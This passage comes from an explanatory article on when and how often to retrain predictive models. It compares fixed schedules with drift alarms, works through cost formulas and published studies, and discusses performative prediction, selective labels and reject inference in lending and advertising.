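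The two delays differ greatly in length, however, so the losses are better compared per day. Old embeddings lost about 0.076 points per day and the old model 0.019, so the embeddings lost value about four times as fast. Either loss may grow unevenly, which would change the comparison. Still, the figures support updating the inputs frequently at least as strongly as updating the model frequently. The company recalculates a user's embedding after each advert click because doing so after every recorded event would cost much more.

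### Purchases that come later

Predicting purchases is harder than predicting clicks because people may buy days or weeks after they click. Suppose 4% of people who click on an advert eventually buy. Half of these purchases happen within a day, 90% within a week and all within 30 days.

If a team trains a model on day-old clicks and counts everyone who has not yet bought as a non-buyer, the model will learn a purchase rate of 2%. With week-old clicks, it will learn 3.6%. If the team waits 30 days, the model will learn the correct 4%, but from month-old data. Training more often can't solve this problem and may make the errors worse if it relies on newer, less complete outcomes.

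The team could double the one-day rate, because half of purchases normally arrive on the first day. But the delay can also drift. If shoppers begin to wait for a sale and only 30% of purchases arrive on the first day, the recorded rate is 1.2% and the corrected estimate is 2.4%. Demand would appear to have fallen, although people are only buying later.

Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling Delayed Feedback in Display Advertising*, addressed the problem by modelling the purchase and its delay together. If someone clicked an hour ago and has not bought anything, the method treats the outcome as largely unknown. If a month has passed without a purchase, it treats the person as a non-buyer. This lets a company use recent clicks without waiting for every purchase, as long as the model of the delay is up to date.

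### Marketing mix models and experiments

A marketing mix model estimates how much each kind of advertising contributes to sales. It usually relies on weekly totals of sales and spending, with adjustments for prices, seasons and other influences. Two years of data contain only 104 weekly observations, so a monthly update adds about 4% more, and the new estimates still depend mostly on old data.

A marketing team soon knows its actual sales but never directly observes what sales would have been without the advertising. A model can predict total sales well and still credit television with purchases that search adverts caused. The team would not find this mistake by monitoring the model's prediction error.

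Experiments can. A company might stop one kind of advertising in randomly chosen regions and compare sales there with sales elsewhere. Marketing teams then "calibrate" the mix model to the result, which is a third use of the word. One simple method weights each estimate by the inverse of its squared standard error:

combined estimate = (m / s_m² + e / s_e²) / (1 / s_m² + 1 / s_e²)

where m is the model's estimate, e is the experiment's, and s_m and s_e are their standard errors. Suppose the model estimates that each dollar of advertising brings in $3 of sales, with a standard error of $1, and an experiment estimates $1.50, with a standard error of $0.50. The combined estimate is $1.80, much closer to the more precise experiment.

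Two widely used open-source packages include versions of this idea. Google's Meridian lets analysts use experimental results to set the model's initial assumptions about returns, and Meta's Robyn can favour models whose estimates agree with experiments. Robyn can also refresh an existing model with new data, though its documentation recommends building a new one when most of the data are new or the analyst wants to add variables.

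Experimental results also become outdated. A test from a quiet summer may be a poor guide to the weeks before Christmas, and competitors may change their advertising. A model update that adds new sales figures but keeps an old experimental result can therefore preserve an outdated estimate.

Snap uses experiments more directly. Its models estimate how much an advert changes each person's behaviour, and every week the company trains them further on newly completed experiments. In one comparison, researchers changed only the age limit for selecting experiments. With a 90-day limit, the models scored 0.53 on a measure of how well they ranked people by the effect of an advert. With a 180-day limit, the score fell to 0.43, even though more experiments were eligible. The reported margins were 0.06 and 0.05, so the ranges just overlap. The result fits the idea that older experiments had become misleading,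 but it isn't conclusive.

### Reasons for a schedule

A schedule makes most sense when a model gets worse at a steady rate, as with the daily loss in *X-split Argus*. There is no particular day on which something goes wrong, and the engineers already know roughly how much worse the model will get if they wait another day. Organisations can also plan for some abrupt changes. The Dutch insurer knew the date of the health insurance reform in advance, although it could not know how customers would respond.

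Lenders also update on a schedule because outcomes arrive late, and real drift may go undetected until they do. A scheduled update uses the newest completed outcomes even if no monitor has detected a change, though those outcomes may still describe last year's borrowers.

A business may also have a natural date for updating its models. Dutch customers typically change health insurer at most once a year, so an insurer gets most of its new evidence about churn in one annual batch. Retraining every week between those batches would add little. The insurer could instead prepare a new model after each switching season and use it before the next.

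Schedules also help organisations plan their checks. A bank needs developers to build a new model, independent specialists to challenge it and technical staff to install it. If the bank relied only on alarms, a recession could trigger many at once because its models use similar data and assumptions. The validation team would then be busiest just when managers needed quick decisions. A regular cycle spreads out some of this work, but the bank still needs a way to handle emergencies. SR 26-2 allows for this: a bank may sometimes use a model before validation is complete, with extra controls.

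Keeping a model fixed between scheduled updates makes results easier to compare. Suppose a lender's approval rate falls from 80% to 70% in a quarter. If the model and cutoff stayed the same, the lender can look for a change in its applicants or a fault in its data. If it replaced the model several times, it must also work out how much each version contributed to the fall. Marketing teams face the same problem when they want to know whether sales improved because of a campaign or because a new model selected better customers.

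The cost of updating a model matters most when outcomes arrive quickly. For a churn model, the main expense is often staff time, since someone has to collect and clean the data and check the estimates. Risselada and colleagues therefore recommend automating more of the work. Advertising platforms have largely done this already, and *X-split Argus* needs little extra computing for its daily update. Once updates are automated, deciding each day whether to update could take more effort than updating.

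## Is a fixed schedule better than waiting for an alarm, and how often should a model be updated?

A fixed schedule tends to work better when a model gets worse steadily and updates are cheap. An alarm can save money when harmful changes are rare, large and quick to show up in the outcomes. The right frequency depends on the cost of an update and the cost of using an outdated model.

### The cheapest interval

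Suppose an update costs c and brings the model fully up to date. Afterwards the model falls behind at a steady rate. The excess loss is the money the firm loses each month because its model is out of date, and it grows by a every month. If the firm updates every T months, the excess loss climbs from 0 to aT and averages aT/2. With the cost of the updates included, the average monthly cost is

c/T + aT/2

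The derivative, −c/T² + a/2, is zero when

T = √(2c/a)

and the monthly cost is then √(2ac). Take an invented update cost of $20,000 and an excess loss that grows by $1,000 a month. The best interval is √40, or about 6.3 months, and the cost is about $6,300 a month.

| Months between updates | Updates, per month | Excess loss, per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 | $500 | $20,500 |
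| 3 | $6,667 | $1,500 | $8,167 |
| 6.3 | $3,162 | $3,162 | $6,325 |
| 12 | $1,667 | $6,000 | $7,667 |
| 24 | $833 | $12,000 | $12,833 |

The total cost changes slowly near the minimum. Updating twice as often as the ideal, or half as often, adds only 25%. The ideal frequency depends on the square root of *a*, so a firm that overestimates *a* by a factor of four is off by only a factor of two in how often it updates, and it also pays only 25% too much. A rough estimate of *a* is therefore good enough.

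The same formula can give very different update intervals. If an advertising platform pays $50 for an automated update and its daily excess loss grows by $100 every day, it should update daily. If independent checks raise a bank's cost to $200,000 per update and its monthly excess loss grows by $1,000 every month, it should wait 20 months.

With a label delay of L months, even a new model is trained on data that is at least L months old. The delay adds aL to the monthly cost but leaves the best interval unchanged, because aL does not depend on T. With a delay of 12 months, the lender in the table would lose another $12,000 a month. That is far more than it could save by choosing a better interval, so it would gain more from finding an earlier sign of default.

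### What breaks the formula

The formula includes only the reducible loss, which is the loss an update could remove. Case A of the invented lending example had no reducible loss, so no update was worth making.

Excess loss may also stop growing. If it levelled off at $2,000 a month, never updating would cost less than any regular schedule of $20,000 updates. A seasonal model, like some that Vela and colleagues tested, may improve again without an update.

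A model with a short remaining life may not need an update either. If a firm plans to replace a new model after H months, one update halfway through saves aH²/4. At the costs in the table, this saving covers the $20,000 update cost only if H is more than about 8.9 months.

The formula also assumes that every update works, but a refit on too little new data can make predictions worse. Checking more often for small improvements uses staff time that the firm could spend on better inputs.

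The case for an alarm is strongest when changes are abrupt. Suppose a change occurs every 20 months on average and adds $20,000 to the monthly loss until the next update. The monthly loss still grows by an average of $1,000 a month, so the best fixed schedule still costs about $6,300 a month. An alarm that detected each change immediately would cost only $1,000 a month, the price of one update every 20 months.

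Each month that the alarm takes to detect a change adds $1,000 to this average, and one false alarm a year adds about $1,700 if the firm responds with an update. Without false alarms, the alarm is cheaper than the fixed schedule if it detects a change in less than about 5.3 months. A delay in getting labels adds the same amount to the cost of both approaches.

If the loss instead grew by $1,000 every month, an alarm that responded to each small change would cost $20,000 a month. The firm would do better to let several changes accumulate before updating the model, as it would on a fixed schedule.

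### How error monitors work

DDM, the drift detection method, tracks a model's error rate since the last reset. After n cases with an error rate of p, the standard error is

s = √(p(1 − p)/n)

DDM stores the values p_min and s_min from the point where p + s was lowest. It gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and signals drift at p_min + 3s_min.

Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of its first 1,000 cases, and its error rate then jumps to 20%. DDM would signal drift after roughly 240 more cases. If the jump came after 10,000 cases, DDM would need about 640 more, because it averages the error rate over all cases so far and a longer history makes that average slower to change.

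ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent errors and tries different splits into an older and a newer part. When the error rates of the two parts differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, it signals drift and drops the older part. The required difference shrinks as the window grows. In the simplest version of the test, with the sensitivity setting that Dasari used, the two halves of a 500-case window have to differ by about 24 percentage points, compared with about 6 points for a 10,000-case window. A gradual change may never produce a difference that large within the window.

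Both methods track errors rather than the relationship between inputs and outcome. The lender's error rate rises in both Case A and Case B, so a monitor could signal drift in either case, but retraining would improve the predictions only in Case B.

The alarms also depend on which model makes the errors. Iovine and colleagues applied the same detectors to three models on an artificial dataset with gradual drift: naive Bayes, which is a simple probability model, and two decision trees that learn case by case.

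| Model | Drifts ADWIN missed | Cases between ADWIN false alarms | Drifts DDM missed | Cases between DDM false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 40% | 9,728 | 70% | 238,456 |
| Hoeffding tree | 20% | 6,846 | 40% | 1,408 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 30% | 4,365 | 80% | 23,130 |

DDM almost never raised a false alarm with naive Bayes but did so constantly with the Hoeffding tree. A detector that did well in a published test may therefore do worse with a team's own model. Iovine and colleagues tested ten detectors on 16 datasets and found that they generally did worse on gradual drift than on abrupt drift.

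### Schedules against alarms

Dasari compared schedules with alarms in 3,933 simulated runs. The main tests used artificial streams of 10,000 cases, in which the relationship between ten inputs and a yes-or-no outcome began to change halfway through. Each policy could retrain the model at most 5, 10 or 20 times. The schedule spread these updates evenly. One alarm triggered retraining when the model's error rate over the last 200 cases exceeded 27%, compared with a normal rate of about 24%. The other alarm used ADWIN. While a new model was being trained and installed, the old one stayed in use and no other update could start.

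The table gives the average accuracy after the change for models that stayed frozen between updates.

| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error-rate alarm | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No updates | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule beat the alarms by a statistically significant 8.6 to 16 points under abrupt and gradual drift. Under recurring drift, where the relationship switched every 1,000 cases, the error-rate alarm was about 4 points ahead, but this difference was not significant. An alarm can respond soon after each switch, whereas a scheduled update comes soon after a switch only by chance.

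The two alarms failed in opposite ways. The error-rate alarm reacted to random variation, and when new models took effect quickly, it typically used all its updates before the drift began. ADWIN triggered too rarely, and under gradual drift it used only 30% of its updates. Neither problem is easy to fix by tuning. On the card-fraud data that failed Dasari's screening, ADWIN used all its updates on false alarms in 51 of 54 settings.

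Slower updates unexpectedly helped the error-rate alarm. When training and installation took longer, its accuracy under abrupt drift rose from 49.3% to 71.7%, about as good as the schedule, because it could no longer use up its allowance of updates before the drift. A rule that made the alarm wait between updates might therefore have removed most of the schedule's advantage, but Dasari did not test one.

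The comparison also leaves out the money ADWIN saved by updating less. It ranks policies by accuracy under a limit on updates, so a policy that used three updates can score the same as one that used 20, even though the difference would matter to a firm that pays for each update.

When the model also adjusted itself slightly after every case, the retraining policy hardly mattered. Average accuracy on the artificial data was between 77.1% and 77.4% for all four policies, including the one with no full retraining. None of the 54 comparisons in this part of the study, which also covered real data, showed a difference large enough to matter in practice.

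These results come from a linear model. A neural network may respond differently to small updates, and full retraining may change it more. The tests on real data used only the two datasets that had passed Dasari's screening, with three versions of each and artificial drift added. With frozen models, the schedule had a small lead on the Lending Club loans, averaging 70.4% accuracy against 69.2% for ADWIN and 66.7% for the error-rate alarm.

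In Dasari's simulation, each outcome was also available immediately after the prediction. With one-year loans, neither the error monitor nor the small continuous updates could get outcomes that quickly. Dasari expects label delay to hurt alarms further, but it would also leave scheduled updates with older data, so it is unclear how much the gap between the two would change.

### The window dilemma

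Most drift detectors compare older data with newer data, so the result depends on where the data are split. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) illustrates this with a quantity whose average rises from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. Splitting the period in the middle gives averages of about 2.5 and 7.5, so the change looks half as large as it is. A split near either end represents that end well and the other badly. Finding the best split would require knowing how the data were changing, which is what the detector is meant to determine.

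Gower-Winter and colleagues call drift detection ill-posed because, outside simulations, nobody can usually check whether drift occurred when the alarm went off. Better predictions after an alarm don't prove that it did, since a model may improve just because it has newer data. They note that in earlier comparisons, detectors that fired more often tended to do better, up to a point. Bifet's 2017 experiments had already shown that models could benefit from resets at fixed intervals, without a detector.

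They then tested 22 methods on 11 data streams. The table shows the median rank of each way of updating two simple models (lower is better). D3 trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and the table shows the better of its two versions.

| When the model is reset | Naive Bayes | Hoeffding tree |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17 | 13 |
| At fixed intervals | 12 | 13 |
| After a DDM alarm | 14 | 9 |
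| After an ADWIN alarm | 16 | 12 |
| After a D3 alarm | 9 | 9 |

Fixed resets beat DDM and ADWIN with naive Bayes but not with the Hoeffding tree, and D3 beat fixed resets with both models. These results support schedules less strongly than the paper's general argument suggests. A detector can evidently be useful even if nobody can confirm that its alarms correspond to real drift.

The choice of model made a larger difference. Two ordinary random forests, retrained at fixed intervals, had median ranks of 3 and 4. Two forests designed for streaming data ranked 2 and 3, but they could learn from every case as it arrived. When Gower-Winter and colleagues limited them to the same scheduled updates, one or the other of the ordinary forests was the most accurate model on each of the 11 streams. The forest retrained on all past data beat the one retrained only on recent data on eight streams, so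 discarding old data after each alarm would often have reduced accuracy.

Part of the benefit of frequent updates comes from the order of the cases. On one stream of forest-cover data, a rule that repeated the last outcome was right 91.4% of the time, more often than any model tested. A model retrained on the latest cases can exploit this pattern even without drift. A lender can't use it this way, because it learns the outcomes of its loans only after a delay. The tests also left out the cost of updating.

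### Fewer updates for similar accuracy

Alarms did better in a study of malicious Android software by Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*. They sorted samples from five malware families by date, divided them into batches of 50, and trained models to tell the families apart. A neural network trained only on the first batch was right 82.5% of the time. Retraining it on every batch raised this to 96.7%. Retraining it only when an alarm went off gave between 93.8% and 94.9%, depending on which of three alarms was used, and avoided roughly 58% to 69% of the retraining.

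These alarms used only inputs, so they could go off before outcomes were known. This approach suits malware detection because malware writers change the code, which alters the inputs. It would not help a lender in Case B, where the inputs stay the same.

The study compared the alarms only with retraining on every batch. Retraining on every third batch would also have avoided about two-thirds of the retraining and might have been just as accurate. The researchers also tuned their models on the test data because they had too few samples for a separate validation set, so they treat the results as an upper bound on performance rather than what a realistic deployment would achieve.

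### Updating as an investment

Žliobaitė, Budka and Stahl (2015), in *Towards cost-sensitive adaptation*, argue that a firm should update a model only if it expects a sufficient return. They describe a chemical plant whose sensors produce a reading every second. A model that learned from every reading would update about 30 million times a year, although changes that matter, such as a new supplier, might happen only once a year. Measuring the true quality of the product often costs such a plant more than computing does, because laboratory staff have to do it by hand.

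They propose measuring what each update achieves by keeping the old model running in the background until the next update:

gain = Σ [loss of the old model − loss of the new model]

The sum covers all cases in that period. The costs include computing, obtaining outcomes, moving data, and any delay to predictions while the system is busy. If the gain no longer justifies the cost, the firm should update less often or stop.

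This comparison can also be used to check the interval formula. Under steady ageing, the old model is always T months further behind than the new one, so it loses aT more each month and aT² over the whole interval. At the best interval, aT² equals 2c, or $40,000 for a $20,000 update. A team should therefore update more often if its updates gain more than twice their cost, and less often if they gain less.

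In *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023), Mahadevan and Mathioudakis turn the same trade-off into an automatic rule called CARA. It weighs the cost of retraining against a staleness cost, the performance lost by keeping the old model. In their example, retraining a model that predicts property prices is not worthwhile if prices have changed for studio apartments but users ask only about mansions. CARA retrained less often than DDM and ADWIN without losing accuracy. One version of it produces a fixed schedule by choosing the best retraining interval.

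Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, criticize CARA for assuming that the data change very little and for not learning from results after deployment. Their own method measures how past models, typically no more than 10 to 20, performed on later data. It then fits a simple regression to predict performance from the training date, the test date, the gap between them and the amount of drift. This regression can forecast how well the current model and a newly trained one would perform. Because so few past models are available, the method also considers the uncertainty of the forecasts when deciding whether to retrain.

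The method consistently outperformed the alternatives on five real and two artificial datasets. Regol and colleagues found that drift detectors worked well when retraining was cheap but triggered it far too often when it was expensive. A detector's sensitivity setting controls false alarms, and there is no simple way to convert a cost in dollars into the right setting.

They also derived a limit on the number of updates that could be worthwhile over H periods:

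number of updates ≤ H − √(α/Λ)

Here α is the cost of an update, and Λ is the most that one more period of data could change the model's loss per period, measured in the same units. With the earlier figures of $20,000 and $1,000, the square root is about 4.5. A model that will be in use for 12 months should have at most seven updates, and one with less than about 5.5 months left should have none. These limits are looser than the results for steady ageing, but they apply even if the model does not age at a constant rate.

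### Alerts and rollbacks

Retraining can be the wrong response even when predictions have become worse. Suppose the lender retrains its model on records from the faulty application form, in which some salaried applicants appear as self-employed. The new model learns a default rate of 9% for self-employed applicants. After engineers repair the form, applicants recorded as self-employed default at a rate of 15%, but the model still predicts 9%, so a lender with a 12% cutoff would accept loans that lose $30 each on average. Retraining on a fixed schedule could cause this mistake just as easily as retraining after an alarm. The remedy is a rollback, which means restoring the previous model.

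Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, built a system called RAR that chooses among these three actions. It retrains only if a detector has signalled drift, at least 70% of the outcomes in the training period are known, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If there are signs of trouble but any of these conditions is not met, it alerts a person and keeps the current model. A new model first handles a fifth of the cases and then all of them, while the old one stays available. RAR restores the old model if the new one does worse or if the inputs appear corrupt.

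They tested RAR on 13 data streams against simpler policies, including retraining every 2,700 cases and retraining after every ADWIN alarm. They expressed the burden of an update as a number of wrong predictions, so a burden of 100 means that the update has to prevent 100 errors to offset it. The table gives average ranks among six policies, and lower is better.

| Policy | Update cost of 1 | Update cost of 100 | Update cost of 200 |
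|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 1.77 | 2.92 | 4.00 |
| ADWIN alarm | 2.15 | 2.69 | 3.15 |
| RAR | 3.65 | 3.42 | 2.96 |
| No updates | 4.46 | 3.77 | 3.54 |

The schedule performed best when updates were cheap, but it lost this advantage as they became expensive. At a cost of 200, the differences between policies were no longer statistically significant. However, the test put schedules at a disadvantage because it kept the interval at 2,700 cases regardless of update cost. According to the interval formula, a firm whose updates became 200 times as expensive should wait about 14 times as long between them.

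RAR also did badly on corrupted data, the problem that best justifies rollbacks. In one test, Sadeghian and colleagues corrupted flight records subtly enough to escape the automatic data checks. RAR restored old models several times per run, but after the penalty for updates was deducted, it made about 25,800 fewer correct predictions than the ADWIN alarm, out of some 539,000. One reason was that it began retraining before all the outcomes had arrived, so its new models learned from fewer cases. When the update penalty was small, removing the trial period, and with it the possibility of a rollback, improved results on 11 of the 13 streams.

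RAR avoided many premature updates. On a stream with one abrupt change, it retrained twice on average before the change, compared with 17 times for the ADWIN alarm. When real drift followed soon after corrupt data, RAR reached 67.0% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for a version with a fixed waiting period. RAR allowed retraining again once the inputs looked normal, whereas the fixed waiting period was still blocking it when the drift began. Sadeghian and colleagues designed the stream for this second comparison after an earlier test had failed to show a difference, so the result shows only that the rule can help.

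The same study also tested an alarm that counted each update as equal to a set number of errors. It retrained only if the recent fall in accuracy, multiplied by the expected time until the next alarm, outweighed that number. When the number was low, this alarm beat RAR on ten of the 13 streams. When it was 1,000, the alarm almost stopped retraining on the forest-cover data and accuracy fell to 42.5%, partly because of a poor estimate of how long the benefit of an update would last.

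The trial stages would be slow in lending. RAR has to wait for outcomes three times: before it retrains, while the new model handles some cases, and while it handles all of them. With a label delay of a year, the process would take at least three years. A lender would need an earlier measure, such as missed first payments, to decide whether to keep a new model.

### Combining a schedule with an alarm

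A firm can update on a schedule and use an alarm to catch sudden changes between updates. Suppose the excess loss grows steadily by $1,000 a month, and a sudden change adds another $20,000 to the monthly loss once every 20 months on average. Without an alarm, the best schedule is to update every 4.5 months, at an average cost of about $8,900 a month.

If the firm instead kept the 6.3-month schedule and also updated one month after each sudden change, the cost would be at most about $8,300. The saving is modest and could disappear if the alarm took two months to go off or if the firm retrained after many false alarms. Checking for a data fault before each extra update would avoid some of the cost of false alarms. Dasari suggests this kind of combination as future work but did not include it in the 3,933 runs.

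## What happens when the model's own decisions change the data?

A model can cause drift when people act on its predictions. If a bank charges more interest to applicants its model rates as risky, the higher payments make some of them default. The bank's decisions also determine which outcomes it sees, since it never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

### Predictions that change the outcome

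Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. They write D(θ) for the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters θ. Ordinary training assumes that this distribution is fixed, but here it depends on which model is used.

Drift caused by a model's own decisions can be virtual or real. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example of each. If loan applicants improve their finances and become safer borrowers, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) need not. If they only make themselves look safer, both change.

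The idea that a prediction can change what it predicts is much older than machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true. If the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast must equal the outcome it produces.

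Suppose a lender uses its predicted default rate, p, to set the interest rate, and the observed default rate is 4% + 0.5p (the numbers are invented). The lender starts with a prediction of 4%. At the resulting interest rate, 6% of borrowers default, so the retrained model predicts 6%. The lender raises the interest rate, and 7% default. Further retraining gives 7.5%, 7.75% and so on, halving the distance to 8% each time. At 8% the prediction matches the observed rate, because 4% + 0.5 × 8% = 8%. With a label delay of a year, the process would take several years and look like a slowly worsening economy.

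A prediction of 8% is performatively stable, which means that retraining on the data it produces gives the same model again. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss on the data that it produces itself:

- stable: θ_S minimises E_D(θ_S)[loss(θ)] over all θ
- optimal: θ_O minimises E_D(θ)[loss(θ)] over all θ

In the first line the distribution stays fixed while the analyst compares models. In the second, it changes with each model.

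To compare the lender's options, suppose that a repaid loan earns $100 plus $4 for each percentage point of predicted risk, and that a default costs $880.

| Prediction used to set the interest rate | Actual default rate | Brier score | Profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 0.0400 | $60.80 |
| 4% | 6% | 0.0568 | $56.24 |
| 8% (stable) | 8% | 0.0736 | $51.04 |

The optimal prediction is 0%. It is wrong, since 4% of borrowers default, but it keeps interest low, which prevents defaults and makes the remaining outcomes easier to predict. The lender also earns almost $10 more per loan than with the accurate prediction of 8%. But if each point of predicted risk brought in $10 instead of $4, the lender would earn about $95 at the stable point, and only the borrowers would be worse off.

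Retraining will not move the lender away from 8%, because the data collected at 8% are consistent with the model. This is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

1. The distribution is ε-sensitive: if the parameters move by a distance d, the distribution moves by at most εd. They measure the second distance by how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other.
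2. The loss is γ-strongly convex, so it curves upwards around its minimum at a rate of at least γ.
3. The loss is β-smooth, so its gradient changes by at most β times the change in the data or the parameters.

If ε < γ/β, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. Low sensitivity limits how far a change in the model shifts the data, and strong convexity limits how far that shift moves the best model.

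In the lending example, the squared loss has γ = β = 2, so retraining converges if ε is below 1. The distance halves with each retraining because ε is 0.5.

Now suppose the lender gives borrowers with a high predicted risk more help with repayments, and the observed default rate is 17.6% − 1.2p. The stable prediction is still 8%, but the response factor of −1.2 makes ε equal to 1.2. Starting from 7%, repeated retraining gives 9.2%, 6.6%, 9.7%, 5.9% and 10.5%. Each prediction is 1.2 times as far from 8% as the one before. Since a default rate can't fall below zero, the predictions end up alternating between 0% and 17.6%.

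Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that there must be a forecast that stays correct after people act on it. One exists here, but each full retraining moves the lender's prediction further from it. Retraining more often would only speed up the swings. The lender could instead move halfway from the old prediction to the new estimate each time. Starting from 7%, the prediction would move to 8.1% and then 7.99%.

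Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions does not hold. In one example, the outcome is 1 when the prediction is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable prediction exists. Approval cutoffs can cause similar jumps, because a tiny change in a score can turn an acceptance into a rejection.

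Perdomo and colleagues show that, for strongly convex losses, a stable model and an optimal model can be at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. In the first lending example, this limit is 50 percentage points but the actual gap is 8, so the limit is little help.

### Evidence from lending and markets

Most experiments on performative prediction assume how people will respond to a model instead of observing it. Perdomo and colleagues used real credit records but assumed a formula for how applicants would change details such as their number of credit lines. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) and *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) also add simulated responses to credit data. In the 2026 experiment, a standard method for producing ranges meant to contain the true outcome 90% of the time fell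 well below that rate as the simulated manipulation grew. These experiments show what would happen if people responded as assumed, but they don't test whether people do.

Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, provide much stronger evidence that a score can cause defaults. They use a rule that counts several credit enquiries within 14 days as one. People whose enquiries fall just outside that period get a lower score than people just inside it, although their credit reports are otherwise alike. One extra counted enquiry lowered scores by five points on average. It raised the two-year default rate by 3.2 percentage points among people with earlier black marks on their records, but had no effect on defaults among people with clean records. For the people with black marks, Duarte and Fonseca estimate that at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default is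 self-fulfilling.

This is close to a natural experiment with real borrowers. It applies most directly to people whose enquiries were about two weeks apart, and it doesn't test whether retraining would reinforce the effect.

Duarte and Fonseca also show that the incentive to prevent these defaults depends on how the scorer measures success. In the original two-group lending example, suppose that higher interest raises the self-employed default rate from 15% to 20%, and the lender retrains its model. The Brier score worsens from 0.0635 to 0.0700, but the AUC improves from 0.62 to 0.66 because the score now separates defaulters from repayers better. A team that judged its model by AUC would count this as an improvement, even though more borrowers defaulted.

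In financial markets, the best-known case is the Black–Scholes option-pricing model. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites 2003 research by the sociologists MacKenzie and Millo, who argued that the model "made itself true" as traders began to use it. This is a historical case study, so it can't isolate the model's effect as cleanly as the enquiry rule does. Option prices departed from the model again after the 1987 stock market crash.

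### Learning only from accepted cases

Even if predictions had no influence on behaviour, decisions would still filter the data. Suppose the default rate among self-employed applicants falls from 15% to 8%. This is below the earlier cutoff of 12%, so the lender should now accept them. If it earns $120 on a repaid loan, its expected profit is $40 per applicant. But it rejects them all, so it has no new outcomes that could reveal the change.

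If the model had instead predicted a default rate of 8% when the true rate was 15%, the lender would have made the loans and seen the losses. Retraining on accepted applicants therefore tends to correct underestimates of risk but not overestimates. Marketing teams have the same problem when they send offers only to people with high scores, because they never see how the others would have responded.

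Valdrighi and colleagues proved that retraining once on accepted cases can produce a model as far as possible from the one that complete data would give, even without any performative effect. In their example, every applicant would repay, but raising the model's score for one group lowers its score for the other. Retraining on all the outcomes would make the scores equal. But the lender sees outcomes only for the favoured group, 10% of applicants, so retraining makes the scores as unequal as the model allows, and the lender keeps rejecting the other 90%.

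One proposed method is to assume the worst plausible outcome for each rejected applicant, within limits based on similar applicants the lender accepted. In a lending simulation with 400 rounds, this kept the model closer to the stable model than the alternatives did. Reusing data from earlier rounds barely helped. However, the lender must know how quickly repayment can change from one kind of applicant to another, and a lender with a strict cutoff can't estimate that from accepted applicants alone.

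Repeatedly retraining a model on accepted loans can improve it. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) simulated 500 rounds of retraining. The scorecard gradually improved as loans accumulated, but it stayed worse than one trained on all applicants. The simulated population never changed, which favours keeping old loans. By contrast, in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025) found that models trained on this kind of filtered data became slightly less accurate.

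### Reject inference

Reject inference means estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid and using those estimates in training. The simplest version counts every rejected applicant as a defaulter. Another version, parcelling, groups rejected applicants by score and assigns each group a default rate, usually higher than that of accepted applicants with similar scores. According to *Reject Inference* (2025), some specialists attribute any benefit to chance, while others expect moderate improvements.

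Testing these methods properly requires outcomes for people the lender would normally reject, which few studies have. Kozodoi and colleagues used data on 1,967 microloans in Spain that the online lender Monedo had approved at random. Of these, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of the loans approved in the usual way. The table shows how some of the methods performed on the random sample. The last column gives the share of bad loans among the applicants each model would accept, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%.

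| Training method | AUC | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Count all rejected applicants as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Ignore rejected applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Give more weight to underrepresented cases | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Only four of the nine correction methods had a better average rank than ignoring the rejected applicants. The best was bias-aware self-learning, which Kozodoi and colleagues developed themselves. It assigns outcomes only to rejected applicants who are neither too different from nor too similar to the accepted ones, and only when a simple model gives a confident prediction. The researchers conclude that reject inference has "modest potential".

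They found more to gain from correcting how a scorecard is evaluated than from correcting how it is trained. When they tested a scorecard only on accepted loans, their estimate of its AUC was off by about 0.12. They reduced the error to about 0.01 by filling in rejected applicants' missing outcomes at random many times, using probabilities from an earlier scorecard, and averaging the results. In a calculation with assumed loan terms, better evaluation raised the return on each dollar lent by up to 5.7 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for better training. A lender that monitors drift only on accepted loans may therefore misjudge how its model would perform on all applicants.

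Monedo's approvals were fully automated, which probably made the problem easier. When staff also reject people for unrecorded reasons, such as doubtful payslips, the filter changes P(Y|X) as well as P(X).

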